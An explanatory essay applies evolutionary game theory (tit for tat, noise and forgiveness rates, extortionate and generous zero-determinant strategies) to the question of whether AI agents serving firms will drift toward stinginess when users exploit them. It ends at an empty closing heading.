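# How generous strategies survive among exploiters, and whether AI agents meet the conditions

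## The question, the games and what selection means for an AI agent

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how strategies spread or die out in a population when the success of each depends on how common the others are. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought its central idea into wide use with a 1973 paper on fights between animals. Social scientists later took up the theory because evolution can also mean cultural change in beliefs and norms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains. A long-standing problem in the field is how cooperation survives among exploiters, who benefit from others' cooperation and return nothing. Theorists have found several conditions under which it does, and under some of them selection even favours generous strategies, which sometimes cooperate with a partner who has just defected or accept less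 than an equal share of the gains.

An AI agent that drives a car or answers customers acts for a principal, the person or firm that bears its losses, and some of the people it deals with will take whatever an agreeable machine gives away. In June 2021 Jurgis Karpus, a game theorist and philosopher at LMU Munich, asked whether a self-driving car should be "less polite and more aggressive in order to be useful" if human drivers will not let a polite one in from a side road. His question appears in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), which announced nine experiments in which people trusted AI partners about as much as human ones but exploited them more. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) describes how machines might become less cooperative without an engineer deciding that they should. Machines that learn from their own dealings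 with people may come to expect less cooperation, and may then offer less.

Both versions rest on the same three premises:

1. People exploit generous agents.
2. Exploitation costs the principal something the principal cares about.
3. Principals revise costly policies, and the new policy is less generous than the old one.

A policy here is an agent's rule for how to treat different parties. The drift argument is that AI agents become steadily less generous if the premises hold and continue to hold after each revision. The second condition matters because a stricter agent gives exploiters less to take, which reduces the principal's losses and may reduce the pressure to tighten the policy again. Without that condition, the premises support only one step toward strictness.

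Experiments support the premise that people exploit generous agents, though not in every country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues found the effect in the United States but not in Japan. The premise about revision is probably the weakest of the three, though it looks like common sense. For example, a shop that loses a little to cheats will still keep its lenient policy if every stricter policy loses more.

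The conditions that evolutionary game theorists study affect different premises of the drift argument. When the same user comes back and the agent remembers, a user who exploits it today loses its help tomorrow, so people have less reason to exploit. Reputation has the same effect when the next agent knows how a user treated the last one. The premise about cost fails when the principal gives up little compared with what the relationship brings in. Other conditions affect which way the principal revises the agent's policy. If honest mistakes are common, a policy that never forgives will punish accidents and lose good partners, so a principal looking for better results will move toward forgiveness. If strategies compete over a long period, one that extorts its partners can end up among partners who have stopped giving. A guarded policy, which checks, limits or refuses users to reduce exploitation,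 will also turn away some honest users by mistake, and the resulting loss may exceed the savings. However, the drift argument is stronger if users copy successful exploiters, because exploitation then grows more common over time.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

The standard model of exploitation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns R, the reward. If both defect, each earns P, the punishment. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector earns T, the temptation, and the cooperator earns S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player then earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, since T > R and P > S, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. For repeated play, theorists add the requirement 2R > T + S, so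 that two players cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating.

The donation game is a simple case. Cooperating costs the giver c and gives the partner b, with b larger than c, and defecting does nothing. So R = b − c, T = b, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs are as follows, the row player's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
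| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

*Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms of cooperation* points out that in this form T − R and P − S both equal c. In the table, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by one unit whether the partner cooperates or not. Letting a car in from a side road works in roughly the same way. The driver who waits loses a few seconds and the driver who joins saves more, and the wait is just as long whether or not the other driver would return the favour.

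When the same players meet repeatedly, a strategy is a complete rule for what to do in each round. An unconditional defector never cooperates, an unconditional cooperator always cooperates, and a tit for tat player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Over ten rounds against an unconditional defector, an unconditional cooperator ends with −10 and the defector with 30. Tit for tat cooperates with the defector only in the first round, so it ends with −1 and the defector with 3. It earns 20 against an unconditional cooperator or another tit for tat player.

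Tit for tat owes its fame to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and matched every program with every other. Fourteen programs entered the first tournament and 63 the second, and tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. Axelrod thought it won because it never defected first, retaliated quickly, forgave readily, did not try to outscore its opponent and was easy to understand. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the repeats, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The field suited tit for tat because entrants knew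 the first result and many wrote programs that would cooperate with the winner. The average cooperation rate was 75%. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, Borufsen's program overtook tit for tat. When they added the strategies from a later tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, two variants more forgiving than tit for tat finished first and third, and tit for tat came fourth. In a field of 272 strategies, programs that researchers had trained by automated search took eleven of the top 16 places, and tit for tat finished outside the top 16.

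### Selection and stability

A tournament scores each strategy against a fixed set of opponents, but under selection that set changes. Axelrod also simulated selection, making each program's share of the population depend on its score in the previous round. Exploiters eliminated the programs that never retaliated, then lost share to cooperative programs that did. The few programs that came to dominate were never the first to defect.

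The usual mathematical form of this process is the replicator dynamics. A strategy's share in the next generation equals its present share times its own average payoff, divided by the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy that earns more than the average therefore becomes more common, and one that earns less becomes rarer. The equation applies whether better earners have more offspring or other players copy them.

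A short calculation shows why unconditional cooperation loses when players meet at random and only once. Let a share x of the population cooperate and the rest defect. Every player meets a cooperator with probability x, and so receives bx on average. Cooperators also pay c:

- average payoff of cooperators: bx − c
- average payoff of defectors: bx

Defectors earn c more than cooperators at every value of x. With b = 3 and c = 1, in a population that is 90% cooperators, cooperators earn 1.7 and defectors earn 2.7; at 10% cooperators, they earn −0.7 and 0.3 respectively. If everybody also receives a base payoff of 5, which keeps the totals positive, cooperators fall from 90% to 88.7% of the population in one generation and to less than half by the fifteenth. The average gain from the game falls too, from 2 when everybody cooperates to 0 when nobody does. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the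 Evolution of Cooperation*, concludes that selection constantly lowers the average fitness of such a population, and that cooperation needs some further mechanism.

The result depends on the assumptions that partners meet at random and that nobody can act on what a partner did before. Each of the five mechanisms that Nowak reviews (kinship, repeated encounters, reputation, social networks and competition between groups) relaxes at least one of these assumptions. The calculation is therefore not evidence against generosity among players who remember each other.

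A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everybody uses it, a few newcomers playing anything else do worse than the incumbents. In Maynard Smith's formal definition, where π(A, B) is what strategy A earns against strategy B, A is stable if, for every other strategy B, either π(A, A) > π(B, A), or the two are equal and π(A, B) > π(B, B). In the one-off donation game, unconditional defection is stable because among defectors a defector earns 0 and a cooperator earns −1. Unconditional cooperation is not, because among cooperators a defector earns 3 and a cooperator earns only 2.

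Tit for tat fails in a less obvious way. Among tit for tat players who never make mistakes, an unconditional cooperator earns exactly what everyone else earns, and the two strategies also do equally well against unconditional cooperators. Selection therefore doesn't stop unconditional cooperators from becoming common by chance, a process evolutionary theorists call drift. Once they are common, defectors can exploit them. This kind of drift is separate from the drift argument about AI, and in this example it at first increases generosity.

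### From strategies to agent policies

An AI agent's strategy is its policy, which covers everything that determines how the agent treats a user: the trained model, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), and fixed rules such as a cap on refunds. Selection happens when developers and operators keep some policies, retrain others and withdraw the rest. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that market forces will drive the design of agents, and that an agent's value to a buyer depends on which agents other buyers have. Because of that dependence, policies call for an evolutionary analysis rather than a simple ranking from best to worst.

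Evolution by selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in how many copies each variant leaves, and writers on AI disagree about how far deployed systems will meet these requirements. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a market designed to meet all three. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, answered arithmetic problems for pay. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

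In one version of the market, agents paid a fine for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, they paid for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote but nothing for being wrong. Token use fell from 309 per problem to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The agents did not know the payment rule and received no feedback. Accuracy fell with token use in the second market because agents that wrote out more of their working were also right more often (the correlation between the two was 0.82 across 1,751 agents), although no rule rewarded wrong answers. In a control condition without payments, where agents left at random, neither accuracy nor token use changed significantly.

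Pilgrim and colleagues did not measure generosity, but the mechanism plausibly applies to it too. A firm that keeps whichever support agent closes cases at the lowest cost could end up with an ungenerous one, without any exploiter causing it. It could also end up with a lenient one, if granting a refund takes less time than arguing about it. Whether selection favors generosity depends on which traits happen to go with what the principal measures, and the drift argument assumes an answer to that.

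The underlying model may matter as much. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which language-model agents played a repeated donation game for ten generations. The more successful half survived after each generation. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o, but the design could not separate the effect of selection from that of a bias in how the models rewrote their strategies.

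Users form a second population, which also learns. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who run AI assistants with little supervision, where the less successful users imitate the choices of the more successful. Those users are principals who pick agents to play for them, but the customers an agent deals with can imitate one another too. A customer who hears that a sad story gets a discount can tell one too. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a model in which some people are conditional cooperators. Moral AI makes cooperation credible, which leads them to cooperate where they would otherwise have defected. Selection then reduces their share of the population, and demand for the technology that helped them cooperate falls with it. An agent could therefore lose its market even if nobody changed its policy.

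Results for a single population, including the test for evolutionary stability given above, do not transfer unchanged to two populations. In Axelrod's tournament, a cooperative program did well partly because it met other cooperative programs. A shop's agent mostly meets users and seldom meets another copy of itself, so any reward for its generosity has to come from how users respond.

The mapping is also loose because people design policies. A designer can make an agent stricter before it has lost anything, or keep a loss-making policy for years because the brand depends on it. Designers can also go straight to a rule unlike any in use, such as leniency for returning customers and strictness with strangers, which random variation might take a long time to reach.

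Many copies of an agent also share one policy. A mutant starts as a small part of a biological population, but a developer who updates a model can change every copy overnight. A trick that works on one copy will usually work on the others until the next update. The number of separate policies may be small. In eight of the ten runs of the token-priced market, all the surviving agents descended from a single founding prompt. The replicator dynamics assume a very large population, so they understate the effects of luck and individual decisions when there are only a few policies.

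Payoff is probably where the models fit AI agents least well. In the models, the player who gives up payoff to cooperate is also the one whose strategy spreads or dies out. With an AI agent, a principal bears the loss, and each of the firms behind the agent has its own gains and losses. A developer that charges by the token earns more when a retailer's agent has a long conversation with a cheat, while the retailer pays for the conversation and for whatever the cheat obtains. In training, a developer who rewards the answers that users rate highly will also, to some extent, reward generosity toward exploiters, who have every reason to rate it well. Exploitation pushes a policy toward strictness only when the party that bears the loss notices it and can change the policy.

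## Models of noise and the best rate of forgiveness

If a principal decides to make an agent stricter, how strict it should be depends partly on how often honest parties make mistakes. Game theorists call these mistakes noise. A player may make an unintended move or misperceive what the partner did. When there is noise, a player using tit for tat punishes accidental defections as well as deliberate ones, and a partner using the same strategy then retaliates for the punishment.

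### Why errors ruin tit for tat

Suppose that Ann and Ben both play tit for tat, and that Ann defects by mistake in round 2:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | cooperates | defects (slip) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| **Ben** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

In round 3 Ben copies Ann's defection while Ann copies Ben's cooperation, and they swap roles in every round after that. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each alternates between earning 3 and −1, an average of 1 a round instead of 2. A second slip may end the feud if the player about to retaliate cooperates by accident, but it may just as easily leave both defecting.

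To find the long-run result, suppose that each player cooperates with probability p after the partner has cooperated and with probability q after the partner has defected. Let u be the share of rounds in which each player cooperates once the game has settled down. The partner cooperated in the previous round with probability u and defected with probability 1 − u, so

u = pu + q(1 − u), which gives u = q/(1 − p + q).

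Tit for tat with a 1% error rate has p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, so u is 0.01/0.02, or 50%. Raising q to 1/3 while keeping p the same increases u to about 97%, and even q = 0.1 gives 91%. Forgiveness raises u by shortening runs of retaliation. If a player forgives each defection with probability q, a single slip leads on average to (1 − q)/q retaliations, which is nine when q = 0.1 and two when q = 1/3.

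The 50% figure does not depend on the error rate. If players err with probability e after either move, then p = 1 − e and q = e, and u is one half however small e is. With Axelrod's payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), two tit for tat players then average 2.25 points a round instead of 3, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that even arbitrarily low noise makes tit for tat perform drastically worse, and that some unconditional generosity can repair the damage without exposing a player to exploitation.

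A low error rate does delay the damage, so endless feuds are mainly a problem for long relationships. With a 1% error rate, two tit for tat players who start out cooperating still cooperate about 91% of the time after ten rounds and 68% after fifty. With a 0.1% error rate, they still cooperate 95% of the time after fifty rounds.

### The deterrence condition

Forgiveness also makes exploitation cheaper, so there is a limit to how much of it a player can afford. Consider someone in the donation game whose partner plays generous tit for tat with forgiveness rate q. Cooperating now costs c. It also raises the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round from q to 1, which is worth (1 − q)b if there is a next round. The two meet again with continuation probability δ, so cooperating pays if

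δ(1 − q)b ≥ c.

This inequality is the deterrence condition. Looking one round ahead is enough, because the partner responds only to the last move and each move therefore affects the partner only once. Rearranging shows that q may be at most 1 − c/(δb). For b = 3 and c = 1:

| Continuation probability δ | Highest forgiveness rate that still deters |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | none (the formula gives −0.11) |

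Strict tit for tat can deter exploitation only if δ is at least c/b, which is one third here. At δ = 0.3, even a partner who never forgives cannot deter it, because the next round is too unlikely. As δ approaches 1, the limit on forgiveness approaches 1 − c/b, or two thirds. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) uses 1 − c/b as the forgiveness rate for generous tit for tat in games that never end.

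Errors of perception lower the limit. Suppose that the partner sees a defection as such with probability s and mistakes cooperation for defection with probability f. Someone who cooperates then meets cooperation in the next round with probability 1 − f(1 − q), and someone who defects meets it with probability 1 − s(1 − q). The difference between the two is (1 − q)(s − f), so the condition becomes

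δ(1 − q)(s − f)b ≥ c.

With δ = 0.9, s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the highest rate of forgiveness that deters defection falls from 0.63 to 0.47. With s = 0.5 and f = 0.2, no rate deters it, and a player gains by defecting even against a partner who punishes every defection it sees. Noise makes forgiveness more valuable, because accidents start feuds, but it also lowers the highest rate that deters defection, because the partner's response depends less on what the player actually did. A principal whose agent often misperceives its partner's moves may gain more from better records than from any change in q.

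For the general prisoner's dilemma, the review *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives Molander's formula for the best forgiveness rate when errors are rare:

q = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)].

Each term limits q to prevent a different kind of exploitation. A player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R, but in the next round gets S instead of R with probability 1 − q. This player gains nothing on average as long as q is no higher than 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). An unconditional defector gets T when the partner forgives and P otherwise, and earns less than R on average as long as q is below (R − P)/(T − P). With Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so the best rate is 1/3. Other payoffs can give other rates, although Discover's *Forgiveness Math* presents forgiving one defection in three as a general rule. In the donation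 game both terms equal 1 − c/b, and the formula reduces to the deterrence condition with δ = 1.

The limit is often well above zero, which matters most for the drift argument. A principal whose agent forgives more than the limit has a good reason to make it less forgiving. Below the limit, others no longer gain by exploiting the agent, and in this model reducing forgiveness further mostly prolongs feuds with people who made a mistake.

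### Why strictness has to come first

In a simulation published in 1992, Martin Nowak and the Viennese mathematician Karl Sigmund studied whether selection would reach the best rate of forgiveness. They started with 100 strategies, each with a randomly chosen p and q, and applied the replicator dynamics to their scores in endlessly repeated games with Axelrod's payoffs. No strategy had a p or q of exactly 0 or 1, so even the strictest made mistakes.

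In most runs, the strategies closest to unconditional defection took over. The result changed when the starting population included a strategy very close to tit for tat. Defectors still rose first by exploiting strategies that cooperated with everybody. Once those strategies were nearly gone, the defectors met mostly one another and earned about 1 point a round. The few players close to tit for tat gave defectors almost nothing and earned more than twice as much from each other, so they grew in number and drove the defectors out. A more generous strategy, with q near 1/3, then replaced them, and evolution stopped.

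In *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, Grim (1996) reran the simulation with 121 evenly spaced strategies. Noisy tit for tat had effectively eliminated the defectors by the 250th generation. Over thousands of generations, it then gave way to strategies with forgiveness rates of 0.1, then 0.2 and finally 0.3.

The payoffs explain why the generous strategy could not have displaced the defectors alone. In a population that otherwise consists of defectors, tit for tat with 1% errors outscores them once it makes up a little under 1% of the population. A strategy that forgives a third of defections needs a share of about 35%, because it keeps cooperating with defectors a third of the time. Once the defectors are gone, the generous strategy has the advantage. A newcomer who forgives a third of defections earns about 2.92 points a round against tit-for-tat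 players, who earn only 2.25 from one another.

Nowak and Sigmund discovered this partly by accident. According to Discover, generous strategies won all their early runs because Nowak's homemade random number generator produced too many strategies like tit for tat. When Nowak corrected it, defectors won every time, and it took two weeks to find that starting with about 1% tit for tat was enough to reverse the outcome. Sigmund compared the strict players to a police force that helps others but dies out once it has done its work.

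The generous strategy's eventual success also depends on the model's unrealistic assumption that a strategy can become extremely rare without dying out. In Grim's rerun, the strategy with q = 0.3 fell to less than a trillionth of its original share before it recovered. Grim calculated that it would need a population in the hundreds of trillions to survive. In any real population it would have died out, and only a new mutation could have brought it back.

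Developers don't face that obstacle, since they can bring back a lenient policy years after withdrawing the last one. But the order of events may still matter to them. Where most users are exploiters, a strict agent loses less money than a lenient one and gives users more reason to change. On this model, we would expect agents to become stricter before generosity spreads, so a few years of stricter agents would not by themselves confirm the drift argument.

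### Contrition, win-stay lose-shift and the noisy tournaments

A partner can exploit random forgiveness by defecting on purpose and letting it pass for an accident. Axelrod, in *The Complexity of Cooperation*, describes a demonstration at a 1988 conference in which an American and a Soviet security specialist played nine rounds. Each move had a one-in-six chance of coming out wrong. The American defected six times, and the Soviet player put most of these defections down to error, though only one was. The American had expected forgiveness and exploited it, and won by 25 points to 15.

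Predictable forgiveness is even worse. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won Axelrod's first tournament. But it came 24th in the second, Discover reports, because some entrants had written programs that defected every other round. Such a program alternately earns 5 and 3 points against tit for two tats and never triggers retaliation.

Contrite tit for tat avoids this weakness by repairing only its own mistakes. It starts out content and cooperates. If the partner defects against it while it is content, it becomes provoked and defects until the partner cooperates again. If it defects by accident, it becomes contrite. It then cooperates in the next round, accepts the partner's retaliation without answering it, and becomes content again. Two contrite players return to mutual cooperation two rounds after a slip, and a deliberate defector gains nothing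 extra. But contrition doesn't repair the other side's mistakes, so if a plain tit for tat partner defects by accident, the two keep retaliating until another error ends the cycle.

A win-stay lose-shift player repeats its last move if it earned one of the two higher payoffs (T or R) and switches if it earned P or S. When two such players meet and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then both cooperate again. Against an unconditional defector, however, the strategy keeps switching, so it cooperates every second round. In the donation game the defector then earns b/2 a round on average, which is more than the b − c from mutual cooperation whenever c is more than half of b. With b = 3, the defector averages 1.5 a round, while mutual cooperation earns 2 if c = 1 and 1 if c = 2.

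Baek and colleagues found the same dividing line in simulated evolution among 16 deterministic strategies that remember one round. When cooperating reduced a player's own payoff only slightly, win-stay lose-shift was the most common strategy, with a long-run share of 26.0% against 10.9% for unconditional defection. When cooperating reduced it a lot, win-stay lose-shift's share fell to 7.8% and unconditional defection's rose to 26.6%. Win-stay lose-shift also depends on the players moving at the same time. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that if players take turns and sometimes err, every stable cooperative strategy with a one-round memory has to randomise after mutual defection, and none of these strategies is evolutionarily stable. Since a user and an agent normally take turns, the turn-taking results probably apply better to them.

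Tournaments with noise broadly support forgiveness. In the one that Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, organised, tit for tat did rather poorly, while strategies that cooperated more than their partners did were quite effective. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, went back to the 63 programs of Axelrod's second tournament and reversed 1% of moves at random. Each new strategy played all 63, and *The Complexity of Cooperation* reprints the results:

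| Strategy | Result against the 63 programs |
|---|---|
| Generous tit for tat (q = 0.1) | outscored all 63 |
| Contrite tit for tat | outscored all but five |
| Win-stay lose-shift with 10% forgiveness | ranked below 48 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | ranked below 55 |

Wu and Axelrod then added the four newcomers to the population and let success determine each strategy's share for 2,000 generations. Generous tit for tat did well early on and then faded, while contrite tit for tat ended with 97% of the population. Both versions of win-stay lose-shift had fallen below one part in a million by the hundredth generation. Generosity helped at first because the 63 programs were written before noise was a concern and did not correct their own errors, so a strategy did better by correcting errors for them. As selection removed the programs that coped badly with noise, each remaining player could rely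 on the others to correct their own mistakes.

More recent tournaments include many more strategies. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies. They found no strategy that did well everywhere, but they recommend generosity where there is noise and readiness to retaliate where matches are short. A program named DBS did best in their noisy tournaments. It builds a model of its opponent and uses it to tell accidents from real changes in behaviour. DBS also won clearly at 5% noise in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, although it took six times as long to run as one of its closest rivals. Forgiving at random looks like a simple substitute for working out whether a defection was an accident, and players that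 can work this out do better.

### Generosity among neighbours

In all these models everybody plays everybody. Grim also placed the strategies on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, where each cell played only its immediate neighbours and then copied the highest scorer among them if it had done better. In the simplest version the winner was usually only slightly more forgiving than tit for tat (q = 0.1), because more generous strategies died out in the first few generations. When Grim kept introducing small clusters of randomly chosen strategies, which let strategies that had died out return, those with q = 0.5 or 0.6 came to dominate.

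A single player who forgives half of all defections cannot invade a grid of players who forgive a third, but a block of four can, because its members earn well from one another. Grim found by computer search, but did not prove, that the most generous strategy no small cluster could completely displace had q of about 2/3, twice the rate in the model without a grid. Generosity also spread on the grid without tit for tat having to win first, so the need for a strict strategy to come first seems limited to populations that mix freely. Little of this applies to a shop's agent, which has no generous neighbours to earn from. It may apply better to agents that trade mainly with a few familiar agents.

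### Noise between an AI agent and a user

Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, define noise as a discrepancy between intended and actual outcomes for a partner, such as an email that goes unanswered because a network is down. Dealings with AI agents produce plenty of it. For example, an agent promises a refund, the payment tool fails, and the customer concludes that the shop has cheated. An agent asked to "cancel the second one" cancels the wrong order. Users err too: someone whose card has expired can look like someone who is trying not to pay. Some noise lies purely in perception, as when an agent reads a clumsy complaint as an attempt at fraud. (Being wrong about what kind of person the user is, as opposed to what the user did, is a separate problem.)

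The models treat each error as independent of the last, which fits AI agents poorly. A language model that misreads a phrase will often misread it again, whoever uses it. If every round brings a new false accusation, forgiving a third of them will not end the feud unless someone also fixes the misreading.

AI agents can reduce noise in ways that the models leave out. An agent can ask the user to confirm an unclear request, and it can check a log to see whether its own tool failed. If it did, the agent can behave like contrite tit for tat by admitting the mistake, fixing it and not retaliating if the user replies angrily. Exploiters gain very little from this, as long as the log is reliable enough for the agent to detect when a user has invented a failure.

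So there is clearly noise between agents and users, but whether it gives a principal a reason to forgive depends on what honest users do after a wrongful refusal. In a long repeated donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and 1% errors, if users play tit for tat, a strict agent earns 1.00 a round and an agent that forgives a third of defections earns 1.88. If users keep cooperating whatever the agent does, the strict agent earns 1.990 and the forgiving one 1.987. Against users who always defect, the forgiving agent earns about 0.32 a round less than the strict one. So if all honest users retaliate, the forgiving agent does better overall until defectors make up about 73% of users, assuming that their share stays fixed and that they deal with the agent for as long as other users do. If honest users never retaliate, the strict agent does better whatever the share of defectors. A shop whose customers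 go elsewhere after one false accusation therefore has a strong reason to run a forgiving agent, while a monopoly or public office whose users can't leave has much less reason to.

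## Models of extortion and generosity in evolving populations

A generous player forgives some defections and accepts that the partner will sometimes come out ahead. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can do the reverse, using a simple rule to hold the partner to an unfair split of the gains whatever the partner does. Theorists had generally assumed this was impossible. If such extortion spread, it would leave little room for generosity. But when other theorists had extortionate and generous strategies compete in large populations, the generous ones did well and the extortionate ones didn't.

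### How one player can fix the relation between two payoffs

Let S_X and S_Y be the average payoffs per round of players X and Y in a very long game. With what Press and Dyson called a zero-determinant strategy, X can force the relation

S_X − κ = χ(S_Y − κ), with χ at least 1.

X chooses both constants. The baseline κ (kappa) is the payoff from which X measures gains and losses, and χ (chi) sets how unequally the two players share them. The name "zero-determinant" comes from the original proof, in which X's choice makes the determinant of a certain matrix zero.

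Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a simpler proof, which also shows how to play such a strategy. After each round, X takes 1 if she has just cooperated or 0 if she has just defected, and adds

φ[(X's payoff − κ) − χ(Y's payoff − κ)],

where φ (phi) is a small positive constant. The total is her probability of cooperating in the next round. The added term is therefore the change in X's probability of cooperating from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling. So the bracket averages zero too, which is the relation that X wanted. Y's strategy plays no part in the argument.

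X extorts when κ = P, the payoff from mutual defection. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, P is 0, so χ = 2 gives S_X = 2S_Y. With φ = 1/7, X cooperates with probability 5/7 after Y has cooperated and never after Y has defected. After mutual cooperation, the rule gives 1 + (2 − 4)/7 = 5/7. If Y always cooperates, X earns 3 − 5/7 = 16/7 a round, or about 2.29, and Y earns 3 × 5/7 − 1 = 8/7, or about 1.14. Y can't do better with any other strategy, because each time it cooperates it gives up 1 and gets back 15/7 on average.

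X is generous when κ = R, the payoff from mutual cooperation, which is 2 here. With χ = 2, X falls short of 2 by twice as much as Y does. With φ = 1/7 again, X always cooperates after Y has cooperated, and cooperates with probability 2/7 after Y has defected. This is generous tit for tat with a forgiveness rate of 2/7. If Y always defects, X earns −2/7 and Y earns 6/7, so X falls short of 2 by 16/7 and Y by 8/7.

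| How often Y cooperates | Extortionate X | Y | Generous X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2.29 | 1.14 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.14 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 1.43 |
| Never | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.29 | 0.86 |

Y does best by always cooperating in both cases, but gets much less for it from the extortioner.

Press and Dyson were mainly interested in partners who learn. In their simulations, which used Axelrod's payoffs, X played a fixed extortionate strategy with χ = 5, while Y kept making small changes to his strategy that raised his own score. In all ten runs they plot, Y ended up cooperating fully and earning 1.59 a round against X's 3.94. Remembering more rounds would not have helped him. He could do better only by recognising that X might change her strategy too. He could then refuse to cooperate, lowering both scores, in the hope of better terms. People facing extortionate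 programs in experiments often do this. But refusing is useless if X has fixed her strategy and will not reconsider it.

### Why extortion fails in large populations

An extortioner never earns less than its partner, but selection acts on average earnings across all pairings, and extortioners earn nothing from each other. If both players enforce χ = 2, then S_X = 2S_Y and S_Y = 2S_X, so both must be zero.

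The two strategies worked out above show how a player can lose every unequal match and still win overall:

| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner earns** | 0 | 1.33 |
| **Generous player earns** | 0.67 | 2 |

When an extortioner meets a generous player, the extortioner earns twice as much. But against either type of partner, a generous player earns 0.67 more than an extortioner would, so in a large population generous players earn more on average whatever the mix. This advantage shrinks in small populations because nobody plays against themselves, so an extortioner meets one fewer extortioner and one more generous player than a generous player does. With three players the two strategies earn the same, and with two the extortioner earns more.

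Hilbe and colleagues found the same pattern when they let populations evolve among all strategies that remember only the previous round. With the payoffs they used, selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten players. In larger populations, strategies close to win-stay lose-shift took over. Extortioners still helped cooperation get started, much as tit for tat does. They earn as much as unconditional defectors in a population of defectors, so they can become common there by chance, and more cooperative strategies can then displace them.

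Extortioners spread among unconditional cooperators until they meet each other often enough to lose their advantage. With b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2, Hilbe and colleagues' formula puts this point at 20% of the population.

### How much generosity is robust

In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) asked which strategies can resist replacement in a finite population. In a population of N players, a newcomer whose strategy makes no difference to anyone's payoff takes over by chance with probability 1/N. Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if no newcomer can replace it with probability greater than 1/N. Unconditional defection is not robust. Baek and colleagues calculated that a single tit for tat player takes over a population of 100 unconditional defectors with probability 0.013, above the 0.01 threshold.

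Among zero-determinant strategies, only generous ones are robust, and only if they are not too generous. Stewart and Plotkin derived the limit for weak selection, where differences in payoff have only a small effect on who copies whom. Using χ as above (theirs is the inverse), a strategy with κ = R is robust if χ is greater than 1 and

χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1).

The limit is 1.73 for ten players and 1.97 for a hundred, and approaches 2 as the population grows. For two players it is 1, so no generous strategy qualifies. The example with χ = 2 is therefore slightly too generous for any finite population.

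For generous tit for tat with b = 3 and c = 1, the limit of 1.97 corresponds to a forgiveness rate of about 28%, less than half of the 67% that the deterrence condition allows in an endless game. The rate is lower mainly because a robust strategy must also withstand newcomers who exploit the existing players while cooperating fully with each other. If the only newcomers were unconditional defectors, generous tit for tat would be robust in a large population with a forgiveness rate of up to 57%.

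Stewart and Plotkin then ran simulations with b = 3 and c = 1. When they allowed only zero-determinant strategies, populations of 100 that started out extortionate evolved toward generosity. When they allowed every strategy with a one-round memory, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. Selection therefore strongly favoured these strategies, but they make up such a tiny part of the available range that populations need not have been generous most of the time. In very small populations, extortioners were common and generous strategies were almost absent.

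### Partners and rivals

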